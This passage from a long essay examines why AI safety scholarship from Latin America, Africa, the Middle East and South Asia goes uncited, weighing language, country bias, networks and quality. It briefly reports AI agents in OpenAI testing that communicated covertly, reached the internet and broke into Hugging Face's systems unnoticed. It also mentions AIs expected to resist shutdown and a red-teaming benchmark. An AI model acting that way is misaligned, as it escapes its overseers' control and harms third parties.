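A ratio of 1 means no preference. In articles written in Indonesian, more than 25% of references are to other Indonesian works, though Indonesian made up 2.69% of publications in 2023. The ratio for Indonesian is therefore at least 25 ÷ 2.69, or about 9.3. English made up 85.51% of publications that year, so an author who cited only English works would have a ratio of 100 ÷ 85.51, or about 1.17.

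These ratios are illustrative because they combine data from different years. Authors mostly cite older work, and English used to have a larger share of publications (93.86% in 1990). With that share, the ratio for English could be at most 1.07. Indonesian was almost absent in 1990, so its ratio would be even higher than 9.3.

A low ratio for English therefore doesn't show that English-language authors read widely. The ratio is 1 for someone who reads every language and cites each in proportion, and at most 1.17 for someone who reads only English. The other languages' share of references is more informative. Together they produced 14.49% of publications in 2023 but received 1.11% of the references, about a thirteenth of their proportional share. Even measured against their 1990 share of publications, 6.14%, they received less than a fifth of what would be proportional. Many of those references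 came from articles in languages such as Indonesian, so English-language articles must cite foreign-language work even less.

The true imbalance is probably smaller. Only 54.8 million of the publications came with reference lists, and the lists are missing more often for non-English publications, which would contain most of the citations to non-English work.

The ratio also does not measure authors' native languages, because it compares only the languages of documents. A Brazilian who writes in English and cites English sources adds to the dominance of English. Even in Brazil, Ecuador and Angola, which publish relatively little in English, at least 92% of references are to English works, so safety researchers who cite only English works are behaving much like other scientists. Scholars in the four regions therefore often overlook local work themselves, as Furtado and Evangelista did when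 they cited nothing by Corrêa.

The humanities depend less on English. In the median article in French-language social science and humanities journals, barely more than half of the references are to English works. Fields that rely on books are also more multilingual, since 87.35% of references to monographs are to works in English, compared with well over 90% for articles, preprints and conference papers. The safety community reads mainly preprints, conference papers and forum posts, so it has few chances to come across a book in Spanish.

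A safety researcher who translates a relevant document might reasonably conclude that it is about something else, because "AI safety" doesn't always have a direct equivalent in other languages. *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (Brookings, 2025) records the launch of Brookings' AI safety series, where the Latin American contributor Maia Levy Daniel said that Spanish may not have a perfect translation for the term. The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security. She added that in Latin American laws and policies the idea usually covers requirements that minimise harm and protect human rights.

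Language is a strong explanation for the neglect of articles in Portuguese, Turkish or Persian, but not for the neglect of work from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or India, where scholars publish almost exclusively in English.

### Country

Natural language processing offers a useful test because researchers around the world publish in English at the same conferences. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh et al., 2022) covers about 70,000 papers from the field's main archive. By 2021, the median American paper had 6 citations and the median Indian paper had 3.

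Rungta and colleagues compared papers from the ten most productive countries within each of 13 conferences, journals and workshops. In all 13, American papers were above the typical citation count and Indian and Chinese papers were below it. They also compared papers on the same topic. In sentiment analysis, for example, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations and 65 Chinese papers had a median of 4. Indian authors therefore seem to be at a disadvantage even when they write in English and publish where everyone in the field can see their work.

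Rungta and colleagues found a citation gap within conferences and within topics, but papers at the same conference or on the same topic can still differ greatly in quality. They controlled for conference and topic separately, so some of the gap within a conference may come from topics, and some of the gap within a topic may come from conferences. They say they did not study causes. Most African and South American countries had too few papers to include, and Africa, South America and South-East Asia together produced only 3.7% of the total.

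One possible cause is the number of researchers in each country. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a research community with language models as the scientists. The agents did not favour papers from leading countries over similar papers from elsewhere, whether or not they could see the country. In the simulation, those countries received a larger share of citations mostly because they had more authors. However, size explains a country's total citations better than it explains the count for a typical paper. If the United States publishes ten times as many papers as another country and gets ten times as many citations, its average paper is cited no more often. Language models may also lack the habits and loyalties of human scientists.

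Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, allow for the number of papers in a much larger study, which covers 39.35 million publications from 95 countries between 2000 and 2022. They predict how often papers in one city cite papers in another:

expected citations = α × f(t) × nᵢ × nⱼ × θⱼ × C ÷ dᵝ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of papers from the citing and cited cities, and θⱼ is the cited city's general ability to attract citations. The distance between the cities is d, and β measures how much distance matters. The term f(t) adjusts for the age of the cited work, and α sets the overall rate. C captures the remaining effect of the pair of countries. If C is above 1, researchers in the citing country cite work from the cited country more than the rest of the formula predicts.

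Researchers in most countries favoured work from their own country, and in most countries they also favoured American work. They cited Chinese work less than the model predicted, although the shortfall shrank over time. Chinese researchers tended strongly to cite American papers, but American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese papers.

The evidence that countries favour their own research is more secure than the evidence that everyone favours the United States. The formula predicts the same citations if we double θ for every American city and halve C for every country that cites the United States, so the data alone cannot show whether American cities produce unusually good work or countries favour the United States. The answer depends on assumptions that Wu and colleagues built into the model. Those assumptions allow countries to differ more freely than cities, so the model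 tends to count quality that a whole country shares as a preference for that country.

Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 researchers who moved abroad. After moving, they worked mainly with people in their new country, but the mix of countries that cited them barely changed. Moving abroad therefore seems to bring researchers few new readers. However, most of the moves were between rich countries, and the main model includes only the most productive 10% of cities, so it may exclude most of the places where the scholars discussed here work.

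Researchers can also compare the words in abstracts, since countries that write about the same things should often cite each other. In nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012, citations and shared vocabulary matched more closely among the leading scientific countries than in the world as a whole. In 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in citations went with an increase in textual similarity of 0.31 standard deviations among the leading countries and 0.23 among all countries. The leading countries increasingly received more citations than their vocabulary predicted, and the rest received fewer. Yet by 2012 most countries in Africa, the Middle East and South America received about as many citations as their vocabulary predicted.

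This method is crude, because two papers can use the same words and differ in quality or originality. It also finds that China was over-cited by the 2000s, whereas Wu and colleagues find it under-cited. This method bases expected citations on vocabulary, while theirs uses numbers of papers and the pull of cities, so whether a country is "under-cited" depends partly on which expectation we choose.

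Experiments give little support to prejudice among readers as an explanation for a country gap, though it is the simplest one. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate an abstract in their field. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, but it was attributed to a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one in another country. On a scale from 4 to 20, any effect of the university across all disciplines was probably smaller than 0.3 points. Two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and one of them favoured the less prestigious university.

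Nielsen and colleagues also asked whether the scientists would open the full paper, which is closer to citing it, but the result was less clear. In public health, the odds were about 37% lower when the authors worked outside the United States. The estimate for all six disciplines was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. More importantly, the experiment gave every participant an abstract to read. Safety researchers may be willing to judge a Nigerian paper fairly but never choose to read it, or they may read it and cite a better-known author for the same point.

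A paper's topic and place of publication can also lower its citation count, even when nobody is prejudiced against it. *Science for whom?* (2024) found that Latin American papers on regional topics receive fewer citations on average, and that more of those citations come from other Latin Americans. Articles in the region's own journals are also cited less than those Latin Americans publish elsewhere. This probably applies to Asplanato's agenda for Latin American governments and to the article that Furtado and Evangelista based on Vieira Pinto. It applies less well to Corrêa, who writes about the same problems as safety researchers in Berkeley and cites many of the same people. His thesis is in English, so it would make a good test case. If similar theses from Oxford or Berkeley have many more citations, topic and language cannot be the reason.

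There is good evidence that American papers get more citations than similar-looking papers from other countries, but only weak evidence that readers look down on poorer countries. Most of the large studies provide little evidence about the four regions, apart from India.

### Personal networks

If safety researchers mostly cite people they know, outsiders will have difficulty getting cited in any language. Nobody seems to have measured this for scholars in the four regions, but Roytburg and Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, though this figure should be interpreted with some caution.

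The study started with 20,690 authors and excluded those with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained (22%), 27% had published only on safety, 22% only on ethics, and 51% on both. The field's deep division is surprising, given that half of these authors work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% follows from two others they report. They found that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. If safety authors had 100 collaborations, 73.5 would be with each other and 26.5 with ethics authors. Those 26.5 would be 31.8% of the ethics authors' collaborations, so ethics authors would have about 56.8 with each other. The share within one field would then be (73.5 + 56.8) ÷ (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5), which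 is 83.1%. Since this calculation includes only two groups, Roytburg and Miller must have left out the authors who work on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the division look sharper.

Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of one safety author and one ethics author they could connect through a chain of at most five collaborations. They could connect 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. The two fields are separate, but much of the network's dependence on a few people would exist even without that separation.

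Most of the regional scholars discussed above would not appear in this network. It covers twelve conferences and no journals, and it leaves out authors with only one paper, which most affects newcomers and occasional contributors. A philosopher in Ankara who writes a single journal article on the singularity would be excluded on both counts. Banerjee and colleagues, who test chatbots in Indian languages, are the sort of researchers most likely to be included.

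If the network included journals, many regional authors would count as ethicists. Roytburg and Miller's keywords for safety include "corrigibility", "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", while Segun, Metz and Gwagwa write about dignity, community and fairness. Corrêa, as well as Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi, would probably count as safety researchers or as both. An African ethicist may therefore be outside the safety community because of both where she works and what she studies.

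AI ethics would not necessarily be more welcoming to scholars outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 692 papers on bias that *Whose fairness?* examined, 389 came from the United States and 70 from the United Kingdom, about two-thirds in all. Jehn and colleagues attributed a similar share of existential risk research, around 60%, to the same two countries.

Roytburg and Miller describe another disagreement that helps keep the fields apart, besides the dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Engineers complain that ethicists ask for things such as justice or inclusion without saying how to build them into a system. That complaint could explain some missing citations even if geography and friendship played no part. A researcher designing a training method may read Gwagwa and colleagues on Ubuntu, agree with them and find nothing to use. She would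 be more likely to cite Varshney, who recommends a particular technique.

Collaboration between continents is also limited. Rungta and colleagues measured it with a Gini coefficient, where 0 means a region collaborates equally with all others and 1 means it collaborates very selectively. Between 2000 and 2021, the coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. Both continents worked more with Europe and Asia than with North America, where much of the safety community is.

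However, scientists evidently cite many people they will never meet. In the model by Wu and colleagues, doubling the distance between two cities in different countries reduced collaboration by about 28% in 2022, up from 23% in 2000, but it reduced citations by less than 2%. The safety community may differ from science as a whole, because much of its discussion takes place on forums and at a few institutions where people know each other. This makes the network explanation plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

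### How people from the regions get noticed

Several organisations already connect the regions to the safety community. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has two sister projects. One is a Latin American network that keeps a directory of AI safety experts and works in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The other, at the University of Buenos Aires, researches alignment, existential risk and the testing of AI systems. BAISH members have also written papers on supervising AI systems, some with established safety researchers abroad.

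*Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, the hub's crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, reports that BAISH helped place five members, including directors, in full-time jobs at organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, and that another 20 entered outside fellowships and training programmes. These are real achievements for a small group, but they show how people enter the community rather than how Argentine ideas do. It is also unclear from the appeal how many of the 25 would have found a place without help.

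The ILINA Program in Nairobi has reached foreign readers largely through policy institutes, as with Abungu's paper on highly capable AI. Grace Chege wrote for the Brookings series about companies that let outsiders use or modify their AI models. Such access could help African researchers check models for dangers, but Chege points out that the companies decide what to share and with whom, and that governments may restrict access further in the name of national security. African researchers also lack computing power and, in many places, reliable electricity. Although her subject is local, safety researchers study the same AI systems, which gives them a reason to cite her.

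The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks"), or ORCG, is based in Spain. It began work in February 2023 and advises governments in Spanish-speaking countries. It studies AI, pandemics, and disasters that would block sunlight and ruin harvests. ORCG also helped draw up the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

American philanthropy has paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes a two-year grant of $212,510 for a website about AI risk scenarios, and its *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* describes a grant of $110,000 for policy research and diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America. Open Philanthropy also recommended $390,155 for a research programme on catastrophic AI risk at the Instituto Tecnológico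 Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City.

The three grants total $712,665. Even if the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made all three after January 2024, they would be about 0.3% of the more than $205 million it has given to work on advanced AI since then.

With so little funding, programmes are fragile. ITAM's AI Futures Fellowship has closed, and so has Condor Camp, which introduced Brazilian students to the field. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had already ended some of the movement's outreach in Latin America. When a programme closes after two or three years, its members may not have published much, and students who want to continue usually have to look abroad.

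A funded group doesn't necessarily bring local scholarship to foreign readers. ORCG's *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales* ("Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks") is useful to officials who read Spanish. It explains how AI could cause a catastrophe and recommends that governments write national AI plans and regulations, watch for risks as AI spreads and join international negotiations. But its explanation relies on English-language authors familiar to the safety community, including Joe Carlsmith and Dario Amodei, and cites none of the Latin American philosophers discussed above.

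The Brookings series does bring ideas from other regions to Washington, though mostly ideas about present harms. Chinasa Okolo, who edited it, opened the launch by saying that accounts of AI safety often favour Western perspectives and technical risks. She introduced each speaker as representing a region, such as Latin America for Levy Daniel, who works for the Trust and Safety Foundation, and Africa for Chege. This gives scholars an audience, but as people who can describe conditions where they live. Nick Bostrom can make general arguments without being asked to represent Sweden, but a philosopher from Fortaleza with a general argument about consciousness and superintelligence has no obvious place in such a series.

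### Joining, building or reshaping

People in the regions who want to influence the field can join foreign institutions, build separate ones or try to change what the field studies. Joining is the quickest way to be read. Researchers born in Latin America already work on AI risk at institutes in Britain and the United States, where colleagues comment on their drafts and cite their work. But their papers then count as British or American, regional journals may not become better known, and their former universities lose people who could have taught the next students.

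Separate institutions keep people and money in their own region. The largest project of this kind in Latin America is LatamGPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates and trains on text from the region. Its main purpose is to represent the region's languages and reduce dependence on foreign companies, so it may produce little that safety researchers would cite. A permanent alignment laboratory at a Latin American university would be more useful to them. It could hire senior researchers and study a question for years, which volunteers who meet for weekend research competitions cannot easily do. It would also need a funder, and if it depended on grants from one American foundation, it would be separate in little more than location.

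Brazil's modernist writers of the 1920s used the term *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, for turning foreign ideas into something Brazilian without either copying or rejecting them. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás have done something similar with safety testing. Their MiJaBench takes a method common in the big laboratories, trying to provoke a model into harmful answers, and applies it in English and Portuguese to attacks on different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can change sharply with the group a request targets. Developers anywhere can use that result, which the researchers would have been less likely to find without people who know Brazilian insults.

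This approach suits experiments better than philosophy. A developer can run a test without knowing anything about the tradition behind it, but has to read Mesbah Yazdi to judge an argument that depends on his work. Philosophers need readers who know both literatures, and the regional safety groups are well placed to supply them. ORCG's staff, for example, read Spanish and know the English-language debate. They could cite Latin American philosophers in their own reports and summarise their work in English without setting up a new institution.

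## Is the work uncited because it is weaker?

A reader who knew both literatures might still find few regional articles worth citing. Researchers cite work that gives them an argument, a result or a method they can use, and the fact that an article comes from Tunis or Recife is not in itself a reason to cite it. If regional work is weaker on average, safety researchers could ignore most of it without prejudice, and better indexes and translations would change little.

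### The case for the quality explanation

Some of the articles mainly summarise English-language authors. Mahdizadeh and Banitamim explain Vinge and Kurzweil to Iranian readers, but a safety researcher can read both in the original. Some contain mistakes that a specialist referee would probably have caught, such as claiming that the robot Sophia is self-aware or attributing "maxipok" to Ortega y Gasset. Many do not engage with technical work, so someone designing a test for deception would find no data or method in them. Others were published too slowly for a field that changes every month. Oliveira and Corrêa's article came out in 2023, but its most advanced example was a language model from 2020.

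An article need not be bad to go uncited. An accurate introduction in Persian can be useful to students in Tehran but contain nothing new for a researcher in Berkeley, who would have little reason to cite it. Scholars may also send their best work abroad, as Metz and Gwagwa perhaps did, and publish the rest in regional journals. Readers who judged them by those journals alone would then underestimate them.

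But safety researchers don't apply these standards to everyone. They cite forum posts that haven't been peer reviewed and still cite Bostrom's 2014 book, which is older than every large language model. Some regional work is also original. Corrêa proposes a theory of alignment, Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi reply to Müller and Cannon, and Banerjee and colleagues report experiments. Many summaries lower the average quality of a literature, but researchers cite individual articles, so a low average is no reason to overlook the good ones.

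### An abstract from Egypt

One case appears to count against the regional literature. The English abstract of a 2023 article in an Egyptian journal has nine sentences about existential risk from AGI. The first three match a passage in the October 2022 blog post *Superintelligent AI aka (AGI) can take down people?* almost word for word. The abstract adds "someday" and hyphenates "superintelligent". Its fourth sentence begins with the same comparison between humanity's fate and the mountain gorilla's.

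The shared wording appears to come from the English Wikipedia entry on the subject. Wikipedia's editors have since rewritten the entry, but its introduction still makes the same points as the abstract's last three sentences, in the same order. Both say that a superintelligent machine may be hard to control or to give human values, that many researchers expect it to resist being switched off, and that sceptics reply that it will have no desire for self-preservation. The current entry gives the computer scientist Yann LeCun as an example of a sceptic, while the abstract names nobody. Wikipedia keeps every old version of its entries, so anyone can compare the abstract with the text from 2022 or 2023.

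The comparison shows that the abstract's wording is not original. It doesn't show how the overlap came about, and it isn't evidence about the 49-page article itself. But foreign readers usually see the English abstract first, and anyone who recognised this one would have little reason to read on. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi's abstract can also mislead readers, because it leaves out their best argument.

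### Are the journals bad?

A cruder version of the quality explanation is that the work appears in "predatory" journals, which charge authors a fee and publish almost anything. Khanna and colleagues checked their OJS journals against two lists of suspected offenders and found 521, about 2% of the total, on at least one. Cabells Predatory Reports, a subscription service, included 237 (1.0%), and a list that the Colorado librarian Jeffrey Beall kept until 2017 included 366 (1.4%). Only 82 journals were on both.

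Such a small overlap suggests that each list misses many journals. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method gives 237 × 366 ÷ 82, or about 1,060 predatory journals, roughly 4% of the total. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two lists are independent and include no honest journals. It is too low if both compilers noticed the same conspicuous journals, and too high if they listed honest ones, as Beall evidently did. When John Bohannon sent out a hoax study in 2013, 18% of the journals he had chosen from Beall's list rejected it, while some journals from the large publishers Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and SAGE accepted it.

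Even a perfect list of predatory journals would not identify good ones, because its compilers look for deception, and an honest journal can publish dull or mistaken articles. Khanna and colleagues estimate that 84% of OJS journals charge neither authors nor readers. These journals cannot profit from author fees, so they are unlikely to appear on such a list whatever their standards.

The Directory of Open Access Journals, which reviews journals before accepting them, included 5,312 of the OJS journals, about 21%. At least three-quarters of these journals were therefore neither in the directory nor on either predatory list, so the only way to judge the quality of their articles is to read them.

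### How many articles go uncited anyway?

Many articles in the humanities and social sciences have no citations, wherever they come from. Studies of uncited work allow different lengths of time for a first citation. *Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019) counted articles from 1996 to 2015 that still had no citations in Scopus in December 2018. *Why aren't published works cited?* (Lin, Cui and Hu, 2024) used a five-year window for publications in Web of Science, and *Open Access effect on uncitedness* (2020) used a two-year window. A study by University of São Paulo researchers, reported in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, used three years.

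| Source | Subject | Time allowed | Uncited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaisen and Frandsen | Arts and humanities | 3 to 23 years | 33% |
| Nicolaisen and Frandsen | Social sciences | 3 to 23 years | 22% |
| Lin and colleagues | History and philosophy | 5 years | 60% |
| Lin and colleagues | Economics and information science | 5 years | 34% |
| *Open Access effect on uncitedness* | History and philosophy of science | 2 years | 68% |
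| *Open Access effect on uncitedness* | Religious studies | 2 years | 85% |
| Pesquisa FAPESP | One Brazilian journal on the history of health | 3 years | 58% |

Publishing in a prestigious journal helps a paper get cited but doesn't guarantee it. A comment under Daily Nous' *Philosophy Has High Rate of Uncited Publications* quotes Kieran Healy's citation counts for articles published in four leading philosophy journals from 1993 to 2013. Almost a fifth had no citations in Web of Science, and just over half had five or fewer.

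The rates vary partly because humanities scholars take longer to cite new work. Among the oldest articles in Nicolaisen and Frandsen's data, published from 1996 to 2000, the humanities no longer had the highest uncited rate. The choice of index matters too. In *Myth busted*, Harzing (2025) reports that humanities scholars at the University of Melbourne had 2% as many citations as life scientists in Web of Science but 19% as many in Google Scholar. Harzing also argues that an uncited article can still have influenced its readers.

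Language and the number of authors make a large difference to whether a paper is cited. In the arts and humanities, Lin and colleagues found that 45% of English publications and 81% of Spanish ones were uncited. Some of that gap must come from Web of Science's poor coverage of Spanish-language journals. Across all the subjects they studied, 52% of publications by one author were uncited, compared with 32% of those by two. Çağatay, Dönmez and Kürkçüoğlu each wrote alone, so their articles would have poor odds of being cited whatever their subject.

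If 60 of 100 philosophy articles from the four regions had no citations in Web of Science after five years, that would not be evidence of neglect, because it would match the rate for history and philosophy in general. Rates for whole journals are harder to interpret. *Mapping the Citation Landscape of Libyan Journals* (Atia, Alsherif and Tomzini, 2025) puts 41 of 124 journals in the category "0 or No Data", which combines uncited journals with journals for which Google Scholar had no figures.

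None of these baselines measures what safety researchers cite. A Brazilian article could be cited thirty times in Brazil and never by safety researchers. The right comparison would be with similar articles by American and British philosophers who have no ties to the safety community. If safety researchers ignore 95% of those too, a Turkish philosopher may go uncited for reasons that have little to do with being Turkish. Nobody seems to have calculated that percentage.

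### The same text under different labels

Experiments can test whether readers judge a text by where it comes from. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes the most famous one, by Peters and Ceci. They resubmitted twelve articles to the leading psychology journals that had published them, after replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with invented, obscure ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised that an article had already appeared. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

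This result from 1982 is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles with the prestigious names still on them, so there was nothing to compare the rejections with. If a journal accepts 20% of submissions more or less at random, it will reject at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers are inconsistent.

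Later experiments were better controlled. Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020) searched 3,501 records for their review, *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, and found only three randomised, controlled studies. In one, 347 English clinicians rated the same abstracts twice, a month apart, while the researchers switched the stated source between rich and poor countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, naming a rich country raised ratings of relevance by 4.5 points and willingness to recommend the paper to a colleague by 3.05. Ratings of the strength of the evidence rose by only 1.35 points, which was not statistically significant. The clinicians may have had a fair reason to find a study from a poor country less relevant to patients in England. Matthew Harris, who led this experiment, also co-wrote the review.

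An earlier American study, Harris et al. (2015), had 899 participants from schools of public health, only 9.8% of those invited. According to Nielsen and colleagues, participants were more willing to share one of the four abstracts when it was labelled as coming from a rich country. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the label had no detectable effect on how participants rated the evidence. Nielsen and colleagues' own experiment also found at most a small effect.

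The experiment closest to AI safety took place at a 2017 computer science conference with 1,957 reviewers and 500 papers. Half of each paper's reviewers could see who had written it. According to Skopec and colleagues, coming from a top university multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable decision from these reviewers by 1.58, which would raise a 20% chance of acceptance to about 28%. Coming from the United States multiplied the odds by 1.01, almost no effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Reviewers who could see the names were also more likely to ask to review papers by famous authors or from prestigious institutions.

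*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found a similar pattern at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, although it was not an experiment. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same review scores. Nearly all of the gap was among papers already posted online, where the people making the decisions could find out who wrote them. Those people may have been prejudiced, or they may have used the names to guess at qualities that the scores missed.

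Institutions seem to matter more than countries in these studies, which puts a philosopher at a university that few AI safety researchers have heard of at a disadvantage. But the effects are modest, at a few points out of 100. They cannot explain why a good article has no citations at all, unless an author's institution and country matter much more when researchers choose what to read.

### Claims that newer AI systems have overtaken

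Some regional articles make claims about machines that were defensible when written but are now wrong. Vieira Pinto held that a machine works only as its developer programmed it to, and Furtado and Evangelista repeated this in 2025. But between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found unexpected ways to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. Chomsky's claim that chatbots cannot tell the possible from the impossible, which Rodrigues found plausible in 2024, is also hard to defend now that AI systems prove new mathematical theorems.

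Other claims are metaphysical, and no new system could refute them. If Eslami and Geraei are right that an artefact has no inner unity, a machine that proves a theorem lacks it as much as a pocket calculator does. Nor could a new system refute Naidoo's view that chatbots cannot offer the mutual recognition Ubuntu requires. Vieira Pinto made both kinds of claim. He could accept that a machine had produced a new proof and still insist that the proof solves a problem only for the mathematicians who wanted it.

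A claim that is consistent with anything a machine might do cannot help anyone predict what it will do, so a researcher trying to prevent a machine from escaping has little reason to cite it. She might be ignoring excellent philosophy because it answers a different question. Outdated claims are a real weakness of the regional work, but famous English-speaking authors share it, including Chomsky, who is among the most cited scholars alive.

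### A study that could separate quality from visibility

A researcher could test the quality explanation directly. All the numbers below are hypothetical.

The study would use 320 articles on AGI, existential risk or alignment from regional journals, in languages such as Portuguese, Turkish, Persian and Arabic. It would match each with an English-language article of the same year, subject and type by an American or British author. Translators would put the regional articles into English, and editors would remove names, institutions and journals from all 640. Three specialists would rate each article for originality, rigour and usefulness. That makes 1,920 ratings, or eight each for 240 specialists.

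Nielsen and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations within each discipline. With 320 articles in each group, this study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it could be used to test whether regional articles are weaker on average.

Next, the researchers would choose half of the regional articles at random and, with the authors' permission, post the English versions where safety researchers look for papers. They would keep the other 160 translations private until the study ended. Three years later, they would count how many articles in each group safety researchers had cited. The results might look like this:

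| Group | Articles | Cited by safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Regional, translation kept private | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| Regional, translation posted | 160 | 24 (15%) |
| Matched English-language articles | 320 | 64 (20%) |

Random assignment of the articles would make the two regional groups similar in quality, so the extra ten percentage points would come from visibility. A study of this size would have about an 85% chance of detecting a difference that large. If posting the translations made no difference, the quality explanation would look much stronger, although personal networks could also produce that result.

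To help explain the remaining gap between 15% and 20%, researchers could compare only articles with similar blind ratings. If the gap disappeared, quality would probably account for it, and if it persisted, they would have to look at networks, topics or the authors' names. But reliably detecting a five-point gap would take about 900 articles in each group, and nobody knows whether the four regions have produced that many, or even 320.

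Blind raters can still tell where an article about Mesbah Yazdi comes from, and a specialist who has never read him may mistake an unfamiliar argument for a weak one. At least one of the three people rating such an article should know the tradition it belongs to. Posting a translation also changes both an article's language and where people can find it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to post another 160 articles in the same place in their original language.

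## Do international bodies draw on this scholarship?

Governments increasingly rely on international reports to learn what advanced AI might do. The organisations behind these reports can involve the four regions by giving seats to people from them, consulting people who live there, or citing what scholars there have published. These are easy to confuse, but a Brazilian engineer can sit on a panel without having read any Brazilian philosophy, and officials can hold a workshop in Accra without reading an African journal. So far, the number of people from the regions with seats has grown much faster than the number of citations to regional scholarship.

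### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular survey of research on the most capable AI systems. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues.

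The *International AI Safety Report* lists where its writers work but not their nationalities, so it can't show how many grew up in the four regions. Of the 33 writers besides Bengio, two are independent and 31 belong to institutions in North America, Europe or China. Several work for safety organisations such as Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Forethought. The writers include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described "accumulative" risk, and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

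The advisers are more varied. Of the 29 countries that nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, 11 are in the four regions: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir in Recife and Alvaro Soto in Santiago, work at Latin American universities. Kush Varshney, who drew on Hindu philosophy to criticise current alignment methods, was an informal reviewer.

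Advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. According to a notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel, members advise the chair on content and promote the findings in their own countries. Their advice could bring local research into the report, but only if they know that research. Brazil's nominee, André de Carvalho, is a professor of mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo. The same university publishes *Intelligere*, a journal of intellectual history where Oliveira and Corrêa wrote about existential risk, but a computer scientist has little reason to read it.

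The reference list has 1,451 entries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing. A sample of 93 entries, numbers 22 to 114, has no titles in languages other than English and no articles from regional journals. At least two entries in the sample have authors based in the regions. One, from Microsoft's research laboratory in India, is about training a model in additional languages. The other, from a university in Abu Dhabi, surveys ways of improving a model's reasoning after its initial training. Both are technical preprints in English.

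These entries support the opening chapter, which explains how AI systems work, so philosophy would be out of place there. The chapters on loss of control and human autonomy would be a fairer test of whether international bodies draw on this scholarship, since Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi write about loss of control and Pandya writes about human autonomy.

The 2026 edition also has less room for other regional work than the 2025 edition did. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and no longer covers bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright. Bengio explains that this avoids duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. That is sensible, but it leaves out many of the subjects that African and Latin American scholars write about most.

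*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* criticizes the report's 2025 edition and its two later updates for containing no specific research directives for evaluating AI in the global South. It blames the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which it wrongly describes as the report's publisher. The report came out of the Bletchley summit and has its own writers. The criticism may still be fair, although the report was meant to survey evidence on frontier risks, not to plan how countries should audit welfare software.

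An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), did cite work on the global South. It lists a paper by Marie-Therese Png on the role of Southern countries in governing AI, and an article by Chinasa Okolo on a similar subject. Neither came out in a regional journal. A conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, published the first, and Brookings in Washington published the second.

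### The United Nations scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader membership. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists a country for each member, and 17 of the 40 are from the four regions: seven from sub-Saharan Africa, five from the Middle East and North Africa, three from Latin America and two from South Asia. The count includes Israel and Turkey but leaves out Saint Kitts and Nevis, which is in the Caribbean.

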